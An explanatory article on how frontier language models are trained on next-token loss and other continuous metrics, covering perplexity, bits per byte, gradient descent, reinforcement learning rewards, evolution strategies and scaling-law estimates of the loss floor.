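# Why frontier AI models are trained on continuous metrics that can always be improved

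## What is measured when a large model is trained?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Its output depends on a very long list of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and training finds good values for them. Developers pick a score, run the model on real text, and have an algorithm repeatedly make tiny changes to the parameters to improve the score. For frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time), the main score is the *next-token loss*, which measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of a text. Lower is better, and no particular level counts as low enough. A training run ends when it reaches its planned end or runs out of data or budget.

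Developers used to keep their loss figures mostly to themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Less than two weeks later, his counterpart at Anthropic replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

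### Predict, score, adjust

A program called a tokenizer splits text into *tokens* before the model reads it. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and are often whole words, but they can also be word fragments, punctuation marks or spaces. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

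Training repeats three steps. At every position in a batch of text, the model predicts what comes next. A formula scores those predictions. Then the algorithm calculates which direction of change in each parameter would improve the score (the gradient) and moves every parameter slightly that way. The parameters start random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The model always predicts from the real preceding text rather than its own earlier guesses, so a bad guess doesn't affect the predictions that follow it.

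Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a base model with about a trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are used for any one token. The main phase of training covered 30 trillion tokens, with 134 million in each update, so the model went through roughly 224,000 rounds of predicting, scoring and adjusting. The loss spiked several times early on, mostly on programming data, and came back down each time without anyone stepping in.

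### The loss, worked through

For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the next-token loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. In words: take the probability of each correct token, take minus its natural logarithm, and average. Suppose the text so far is "The train was late" and the next four tokens are "because snow blocked the". With invented but plausible probabilities:

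| Correct token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| because | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| snow | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| blocked | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| **Mean** | | **0.83** |

More than two thirds of the total loss comes from "snow", the one token to which the model gave a low probability. The logarithm heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. A correct token with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. It is zero only when the probability is exactly 1.

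*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, here $e^{0.83} \approx 2.3$. This means the model's predictions were roughly as uncertain as an even choice among 2.3 tokens. For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to all 200,019 tokens in Microsoft AI's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 200,019 and a loss of 12.2. The loss has several other names, including cross-entropy loss, negative log-likelihood and log-perplexity. OpenAI's chart uses the label log-perplexity, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the term with the same calculation.

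The loss also measures how well the model could compress text. With logarithms to base 2 instead of base $e$, the loss is in bits, and its total over a text is the length to which the model's predictions could compress that text without losing any information. The compression works by giving likelier tokens shorter codes. So Pachocki can describe pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

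### Why tokenizers matter

The loss is an average *per token*, and what counts as a token depends on the tokenizer. If a different tokenizer splits "because" and "blocked" into two pieces each, the same four words become six tokens. If the model's predictions about the text are the same as before, the total loss is still 3.32, but the mean falls from 0.83 to 0.55 and the perplexity from 2.3 to 1.7, even though the model hasn't improved.

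The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Computers store text as bytes (one per character, for plain English), and *bits per byte* is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

The four words, with their leading spaces, take up 25 bytes. Dividing the total loss of 4.8 bits by 25 gives 0.19 bits per byte, however the tokenizer splits the words. This correction can be large because the number of bytes per token varies with the vocabulary. *Parameter Golf* (2026), which covers a contest for compact models, reports about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 for one of 8,192.

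Raw text sits at 8 bits per byte. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, ran a megabyte of English news from 2026 through gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and got 3.03. The smallest of the Qwen3 language models that Greene tried reached 0.80 and the largest 0.60. (That leaves out the model itself, which anyone unpacking the file would also need. Count its parameters as part of the file and the smallest model comes out at 4,801 bits per byte, so this is a demonstration of prediction and not a practical way to store a megabyte of news.)

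Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, although many papers, including Microsoft AI's, say it is. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested this by calculating the score for untrained models that guess evenly across their vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so they should tie, but their scores differ. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. The best score went to a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, about 117,000 on Russian, and 504 on Hindi. A comparison across tokenizers therefore includes differences that have nothing to do with learning.

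In practice, this doesn't matter within a model family that keeps its tokenizer. It probably matters between developers when the gaps are small, as they often are. On a set of private code, for example, Microsoft AI measured 0.2441 bits per byte for its own base model and 0.2478 for the Chinese model Kimi K2. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post on Pachocki's article, raises a related worry that OpenAI's published series may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

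### Held-out data and benchmarks

A model can lower its loss on a text by memorising it, so developers check whether it has learned anything that applies to other text by computing the loss on a *held-out dataset*, text that they keep out of training. For its chart, OpenAI scored 13 models on part of its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses a more varied collection of 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. The choice of text matters because a low loss on code does not guarantee a low loss on Hindi.

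A *benchmark* is usually a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software faults to repair, with a rule for marking the answers. The score is typically the percentage the model got right. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) notes that researchers treat such scores as quantitative measurements of what a model can do. These scores are closer to what a user cares about than a loss is.

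During pretraining, Microsoft AI guides its decisions by the model's loss on nearly 40 sets of held-out text, and it gives practical reasons for this. Measuring loss takes little computation because it is the same operation as training, while a benchmark may require the model to write long answers and a second model to mark them. Benchmark scores also depend on things nobody meant to test. A multiple-choice exam partly tests whether the model has learned how such exams work, a skill that tends to appear only at large scale. One programming benchmark mixes two conventions for ending a line of text, which alone can affect a model's answers. Public benchmark questions also end up in the training data because people copy them to the code-sharing site GitHub, often with solutions. Microsoft AI filters for these copies but says that its filters are imperfect.

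### The stages of a frontier model

So far this describes *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, which produces a *base model*. A base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text. When asked a question, it may well respond with three more, because questions on some web pages are followed by more questions.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which keeps the same score but uses more mathematics, science and code, and longer documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this stage as preparation for reinforcement learning and gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as typical. The amount varies, however, and Microsoft AI used 3.55 trillion.

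*Post-training* is everything after that. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good responses. The score is again the next-token loss, but only over the response tokens, as the formulas in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) show.

*Reinforcement learning* replaces the score for predicting the correct next token with a reward, a single number for each complete answer the model writes. In Microsoft AI's recipe, the main part of the reward comes from running the model's code or from grading by another AI model. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. When a computer can check the answers automatically, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and the natural summary of progress is the *pass rate*,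 the share of attempts that succeed.

The stages do not always run one after another. Microsoft AI trained three specialists by reinforcement learning (one for science and mathematics, one for software work, one for helpfulness and safety), merged them by fine-tuning a single model on their output, then briefly trained the merged model with more reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar method for a leading Chinese model, except that the merged model learns to match the specialists' output probabilities.

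Kaplan says explicitly that a base model's pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as honest and helpful assistants. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that the loss is therefore "missing at least half the picture" of a finished model.

### Continuous, and always improvable

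The next-token loss has two properties that are easy to run together.

The loss is *continuous*, meaning that it reflects arbitrarily small improvements. If the model in the example had given "snow" a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.10, the mean loss would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.81. A test of whether the model's first guess was right would have shown no change if another word was still the most probable.

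The loss is also *always improvable*, meaning that it has no built-in endpoint and, in practice, has *headroom*, or distance left between the present value and the best possible one. A loss of zero would require certainty about every next token, and real text is partly unpredictable, so the lowest possible loss must be above zero. No one knows exactly what that minimum is, but models have kept getting closer to it as developers scaled them up. A benchmark score, by contrast, has a known maximum. Microsoft AI's finished model scores 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, so the next model can gain at most three points, however much better it is at mathematics.

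A metric can be continuous or always improvable without being both. A pass rate over many thousands of tasks changes in such small steps that it is nearly continuous, but it cannot exceed 100%. A count of open mathematical problems solved has no obvious upper limit, but it changes in whole numbers and can stay the same for months. An objective is *open-ended* if there is no level at which the task counts as done. This is different from the research field called "open-endedness", which studies systems that endlessly produce novelty.

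### The objective, the metric and the model's goals

"What the model is optimising" can mean at least three things, and arguments about AI often slide between them.

One quantity measured is the *training objective*, which drives each update. In pretraining it is the loss on the current batch of text, and in reinforcement learning it is the reward.

Developers also watch a metric that is separate from the training objective. Microsoft AI combines its held-out losses into a single target in which coding counts for 50%, science and mathematics for 17.5% each, general knowledge for 10% and other languages for 5%. This target is never used to update the model directly, but staff use it to decide which designs and data to adopt for the next run. The training objective and the watched metric also differ in reinforcement learning, where the company's reward includes a penalty for long answers and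 a bonus for reasoning in English, while the progress charts show the share of problems solved.

The loss used to adjust a model's parameters is distinct from any goals the finished model may have. A model trained to predict text doesn't necessarily want to predict it well, or have any attitude to its loss. A model trained for reward may have picked up goals that merely correlated with reward during training.

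## Why does training need a continuous metric?

*Gradient descent* is the algorithm that makes the tiny parameter changes. It bases each step only on how much the score would change if each parameter moved very slightly, rather than building several candidate models and keeping the best one. If small movements don't change the score, the algorithm has no direction in which to move the parameters, so they stay the same.

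### Following the slope

Write $\theta$ for the list of parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the loss on the current batch. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each update moves the parameters the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ is a small positive number. For a small enough step, the loss falls by about $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared slopes, so a great many tiny slopes can add up to a useful improvement. (Working optimisers such as AdamW add refinements, mainly running averages of recent gradients, but they still start from $\nabla L$.)

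Measuring the slopes by nudging one parameter at a time and rerunning the model would take a trillion runs per update for a model with a trillion parameters. *Backpropagation* finds all the slopes in one backward pass. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers, multiplying slopes together by the chain rule of calculus. A full training step then takes only two or three times as much computation as running the model. But because backpropagation multiplies the slopes, a zero slope at the loss makes every product zero, and no parameter receives a correction.

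### The gradient at the output layer

The model's last layer gives every token $k$ in the vocabulary a number $z_k$, called a logit, and the *softmax* function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the correct token is $c$, the loss is $-\ln q_c = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - y_k,$$

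where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. In words, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target.

In the earlier example, the model gave the correct token, "snow", a probability of 0.10, so the gradient on its logit is $-0.90$ and the update raises that logit sharply. An incorrect token with probability 0.40 has a gradient of $+0.40$, so its logit falls, while the logit of one with probability 0.0001 barely changes. With a vocabulary the size of Microsoft AI's, one token of text produces 200,019 separate corrections, each proportional to the error.

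The correction shrinks as the model gives the correct token a higher probability. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's logit is $-0.01$, and at 0.9999 it is $-0.0001$. The gradient never reaches zero, because softmax keeps the probability below 1 as long as the logits are finite. Corrections from different texts can still cancel. If "snow" follows some context one time in ten and the model gives it a probability of 0.10, the upward and downward corrections to its logit cancel on average.

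Thrampoulidis points out in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* that many tokens never follow a given context in the training data. For example, "run" never follows "She is excellent at her role as a". The ideal probability for such a token is zero, but softmax cannot produce zero with finite weights, so the training loss always stays above its lower bound. Thrampoulidis proves that in a simplified model where only the last layer learns, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights forever as the loss approaches that bound, provided the model is large enough relative to the data.

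The fading signal makes training slow. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a toy model of the output layer alone to match the probabilities produced by a fixed "teacher" of the same shape. When the teacher's probabilities were concentrated on a few tokens, as they often are in real text, the loss above its minimum fell roughly as training time to the power $-1/3$, so halving this excess loss takes about eight times as much training. The pattern holds only in the middle of training, when the model has become fairly confident but is still far from matching the teacher. Liu and colleagues also found it in the Pythia family of language models. Most earlier theories attribute the slowdown to patterns in the data, and both causes may well contribute.

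### Why not train on accuracy?

Suppose the probability of the right token rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while another token stays at 0.40. The loss on the right token falls from 1.61 to 1.20. Accuracy, which measures how often the model's top choice is right, stays at 0 until the right token becomes more likely than the other one, then jumps to 1. A further rise in the right token's probability, say from 0.45 to 0.99, doesn't change accuracy.

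So the slope of accuracy is zero except at exact ties, where it is undefined. Averaging over a batch of 134 million tokens makes the steps very small, but the gradient is still zero almost everywhere, because a small enough change to the parameters changes none of the top choices.

Searching for the parameters with the fewest errors without using slopes is hard, even for the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, which separates two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. When no line separates the classes perfectly, the algorithm has to choose which examples to get wrong, and the number of possible choices grows rapidly with the number of examples. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

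The standard way round this is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth score that stands in for the one that is hard to optimise. The next-token loss works as a surrogate for the error rate because it puts a limit on it. If the model's top choice is wrong, the right token has a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Averaging over all tokens gives

$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

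A mean loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees an error rate below about 14%. The actual error rate can be much lower, and the two measures can rank models differently. For example, one model might always rank the right token first but give it a probability of only 0.45. Another might give the right token a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten, and 0.20 the tenth time, when it ranks a different token first. The first model has higher accuracy (100% versus 90%) but also a higher loss (0.80 versus 0.17).

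A smooth surrogate loss gives gradient descent a direction to move in, but it doesn't guarantee finding the best model. A deep network's loss surface has a complicated shape, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a poor solution.

For language models, the loss is more than a substitute for accuracy. "She is excellent at her role as a" can reasonably continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "reviewer". Accuracy gives credit only for the most common continuation, but a model that writes text by sampling needs sensible probabilities for all of them.

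### How a yes-or-no reward becomes continuous

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards optimises the *expected* reward, which is continuous even though the program that checks each answer returns only 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The expected reward is the probability of passing, and it varies smoothly with the model's parameters because the token probabilities do. If the model currently solves a problem in 20% of attempts, its expected reward on that problem is 0.20, and a slight change to the parameters might make it 0.201.

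Sampling can estimate the slope. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $R(y)$ for the reward. The *policy-gradient identity* is

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

with $y$ sampled from the model on both sides. It follows from the fact that $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \ln \pi$. The reward appears only as a weight, so nobody has to differentiate the checker. Backpropagation still runs through the model, where everything is smooth.

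Suppose the model writes eight answers in a group comparison like Microsoft AI's, and two pass. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives each passing answer a weight of $+0.75$ and each failing answer $-0.25$. If all eight get the same result, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The estimate is noisy because the basic method gives a single reward to an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, and every token gets the same weight, including those that had nothing to do with the result.

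### Methods that need no gradient of the score

*Evolution strategies* don't use backpropagation. The algorithm makes copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, and scores each copy. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that led to high scores and away from the noise that led to low ones. The score can be anything that ranks the copies, including accuracy.

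This too works by smoothing. As Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, explain, the algorithm improves the average score of a cloud of models centred on the current parameters $\mu$. If $f$ is the score, $\varepsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its size, then

$$\nabla_\mu \, \mathbb{E}[f(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\, f(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)].$$

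Even if the score $f$ changes only in steps, its average over the cloud of parameters is smooth, because moving the centre slightly carries slightly more of the cloud over each step. The formula is the policy-gradient identity again, with random parameters instead of random token choices.

Few researchers expected this to work on language models, because a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly useless. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a population of just 30. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target (from 100, 50, 6 and 3, make 950). They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and gave every method the same number of training evaluations. Some of the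 accuracies:

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies added an average of 36 percentage points across the seven models, compared with 21 for GRPO. In most cases, evolution strategies also needed less than a fifth as many evaluations to match the reinforcement learning result.

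Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical by giving the noise a simple mathematical structure that graphics chips can process in bulk. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with their method scored 35%, compared with 23% when trained with GRPO on the same hardware for the same time. Their method also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 13% to 30% after 12 hours on 32 chips.

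Researchers dispute how far these results generalise. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained this way lose abilities they had before. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the forgetting result comes from a small training set, one model, one task and one held-out benchmark, so it may show ordinary overfitting. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the direct method is ineffective and unstable at this scale, because nearly all the random directions are close to perpendicular to the useful one. It recommends searching a much smaller space.

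That objection is right about the geometry, but the models still improve. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. For most of the training, every perturbed copy scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. The paper's explanation is that random noise vectors in a very high-dimensional space all have nearly the same length, so they do about the same amount of damage. The remaining differences between the copies' scores still indicate which directions are better.

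That signal is also weak in their simplified model of the update. With $d$ parameters and a population of $N$, the useless part of the update is about $\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$ times as long as the useful part. For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the ratio is about 15,000. This is tolerable in fine-tuning because most of the useless movement apparently does no harm. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that a fine-tuned model's score is sensitive to movement in only a few directions.

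### Has anyone pretrained a large model this way?

Nobody appears to have pretrained a competitive language model with evolution strategies. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which pretrained a 355-million-parameter model with a simple relative of evolution strategies that tries one random direction at a time, forwards and backwards. The loss stalled near 8.5, a perplexity of about 4,900, while AdamW got below 3.0, a perplexity of about 20, in the same number of steps. The estimated gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.00004 with the true gradient, where 1 would mean the same direction, and Ma and colleagues show that this figure depends only on the number of parameters.

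Larger populations help but take more compute. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small recurrent network whose weights are all 8-bit integers, using a population of up to 1,048,576. It reached 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a Transformer (the standard language model design) trained by plain gradient descent. However, the recurrent network took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and plain gradient descent is a weaker baseline than AdamW. Both results are also poor compared with the 3.03 that gzip reached in Greene's test, though that test used different text.

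Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, used an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours, and the models in their main comparison had at most 8.44 million parameters. Splitting a model into two independently trained halves lowered the loss to 1.76 nats per byte (2.5 bits), from 2.00 or more for undivided models on a similar budget. Even in the split models, the output layer learned from an exact gradient. According to their analysis, keeping the gradient estimate equally accurate takes a number of trial directions proportional to the number of parameters, and each trial also takes more computation in a bigger model. The computation per update therefore grows with the square of model size. A model 1,000 times larger would need a million times as much computation per update, compared with about 1,000 times for backpropagation.

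*EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim, describing the use of evolution to pretrain models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. But the runs used at most 10,000 lines of text and 1,000 updates, and the experiments compared the method with gradient training on memory use, not on loss. A falling loss on so little text is weak evidence that the method could produce a useful model.

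Gradient-free pretraining also seems harder than gradient-free fine-tuning for reasons other than size. *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models* (Allaire, Le Digabel and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradients of GPT-2 in the two settings. Most of the gradient's strength lay in a few directions in fine-tuning but was spread over many in pretraining, where a method that samples only a few directions therefore misses most of what the model could learn. The paper's method, designed with this in mind, beat earlier gradient-free attempts on GPT-2 Small but still ended with a higher loss than ordinary training.

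This approach is attractive because it saves memory. Ma and colleagues estimate that ordinary training needs 3.5 to 9 times as much memory as running the model, so a chip that can run a model often can't train it. In their compromise, the main machine computes exact gradients while idle chips run perturbed copies of the model to estimate how large a step each parameter can safely take. With this method, a 770-million-parameter model reached the same loss as with AdamW in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5.

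### What is strictly necessary

A model can learn from a metric that isn't continuous. Accuracy and pass-or-fail rewards both work when the algorithm averages over sampled answers or perturbed models. But with any method, the alternatives it tries must differ in score often enough to show which way is better.

Earlier work fine-tuned models with a single random direction when the score was the next-token loss, but typically used a population of about 30 when answers were scored as right or wrong. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) traces much of this difference to the design and scaling of the reward. Two slightly different models often get exactly the same number of answers right, so their scores don't show which is better. Ties almost never happen with the next-token loss.

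A smooth metric also makes training far more efficient, because it allows backpropagation. Scoring a copy of the model with slightly changed parameters gives a single number. For two or three times the computation, backpropagation gives the slope of the score with respect to every parameter. Without it, nobody could afford to train a model with a trillion parameters.

Gradient descent needs only a slope at the model's current parameters, not a metric that can *always* be improved. A developer could flatten the loss below a chosen level, and training would proceed normally until the model reached that level, then stop. Something else must explain why frontier models are trained on metrics with no such limit.

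## Why can the loss keep falling, and where is its floor?

The minimum of the next-token loss is unknown and hard to determine, and each further step towards it takes far more computation than the one before. In practice, developers have not been able to use the minimum as a stopping point.

### Entropy plus divergence

Take a single context. Write $p_k$ for the true probability that token $k$ follows it, and $q_k$ for the probability that a model gives to that token. The model's average loss over many occurrences of the context is

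$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = \underbrace{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The *entropy* depends only on the text. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it can't be negative. The proof uses the fact that $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$:

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k} \le \sum_k p_k \left(\frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k q_k - \sum_k p_k = 0,$$

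with equality only if $q_k = p_k$ for every token. So the lowest expected loss goes to a model that gives the true probabilities. Suppose that "She is excellent at her role as a" continues with "doctor" 50% of the time, "lawyer" 30% and "reviewer" 20%:

| Model's probabilities for doctor, lawyer, reviewer | Average loss | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0 |
| one third each | 1.10 | 0.07 |
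| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.23 |

The third model gives the right outcome the highest probability but is overconfident, and it does worse than the second, which gives every outcome the same probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

The loss averaged over all contexts splits the same way. The average entropy is the *irreducible loss*, which is the floor, and the average divergence is the part that a better model could remove. A model can be perfectly calibrated without reaching the floor. If it ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency in the language, tokens it gave a 2% probability would appear 2% of the time, but its loss would be very high.

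Missing information seems to raise real models' loss more than miscalibration does. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, adjusted the output probabilities of 45 open models with a correction that had no access to the text. This lowered the loss on new text by less than 0.34%. A better correction might lower it further, but the result suggests that most of the remaining gains would come from learning more about how the context bears on the next token.

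The floor also depends on how much context the predictor has. A longer context can lower the average entropy but never raise it, so "the entropy of English" has a single value only for a given kind of text and context length.

### Prediction and compression

The same floor limits how small a file can get. A method called *arithmetic coding* turns a model's predictions into a compressed file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual next token, divides that part in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The file is a binary number that identifies the final interval. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the tokens.

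In the earlier example, the correct tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so the final interval has a width of $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.036$. Picking out an interval of width $w$ takes at most $-\log_2 w + 2$ bits. Here $-\log_2 w$ is 4.8, which is the total loss in bits. The two extra bits are added only once per text, so for anything longer than a few sentences the file size is practically equal to the total loss.

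Any lossless compressor also implies a predictor, which gives each text a probability of $2^{-\ell}$ if the compressor shrinks it to $\ell$ bits. (These probabilities add up to at most 1, provided no compressed file is the beginning of another.) Lowering the loss is therefore equivalent to making the compressed file smaller. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that no lossless code can average fewer bits than the entropy. The divergence is the number of extra bits a code uses because it assumes the wrong probabilities.

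Some compressors are guaranteed to approach the entropy, but only as the text becomes infinitely long. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) describes a class of them that builds a grammar for the text and approaches the entropy rate of any source whose statistics stay stable. gzip descends from a method with a similar guarantee, but it still needed 3.03 bits per byte on Greene's megabyte of news.

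### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

How quickly do language models approach the floor? The first influential answer came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. (The lead author is the same Jared Kaplan who published Anthropic's loss curve in 2026.) They trained many small models and found that the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$ when data were plentiful, and in the number of training tokens $D$ when the model was large enough:

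$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}.$$

Ten times the parameters cut the loss by 16%, and ten times the data cut it by 20%. Neither formula has a floor, so in both the loss would reach zero with unlimited resources. Kaplan and colleagues knew this couldn't be right and said the trends had to flatten at some point.

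Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with an explicit floor:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The first term estimates the irreducible loss, the second is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. People usually call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model the project produced.

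The exponent for data is about three times as large as in 2020, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the missing floor explains much of the difference. The arithmetic supports them. When training data increases from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens, the loss predicted by the 2022 formula for a very large model falls from 2.93 to 2.34. Fitting a power law with no floor to those two points gives an exponent of 0.098, close to the 0.095 of 2020. The part of the loss above the floor falls quite fast, but adding the constant floor makes the total fall by a smaller proportion.

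Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the 2022 constants, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Adding these to the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten lowers the loss to 1.81, which reduces its distance from the floor from 0.25 to 0.12. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so this takes about a hundred times as much computation. Halving the distance again would take roughly another hundredfold increase.

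Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a mistake in this fit, which they describe in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*. They recovered the data by reading points off a chart in the 2022 paper and found that the published constants didn't match them well. The reported margins of error were also far too narrow. They would have needed more than 600,000 training runs, while the real number was probably below 500. Their own fit to the recovered data was

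$$L(N, D) = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}.$$

| Parameters | Tokens | Relative compute | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

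The two formulas' predicted losses differ by only 0.04 for Chinchilla itself, but their floors differ by 0.13, which is about as much as the first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.814 for the 700-billion-parameter model, slightly below the corrected formula's floor. A formula can be accurate enough for planning the next training run, which is what developers mostly use it for, and still estimate the floor poorly.

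Each set of constants also applies to a specific tokenizer, dataset and training method. Better methods can change the penalties, so the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 don't have to follow either curve.

### Why human skill is not the floor

Models passed people at predicting text years ago, when they were still much worse than people at nearly everything else, and they have kept improving since.

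Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess passages from web pages one token at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, participants were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

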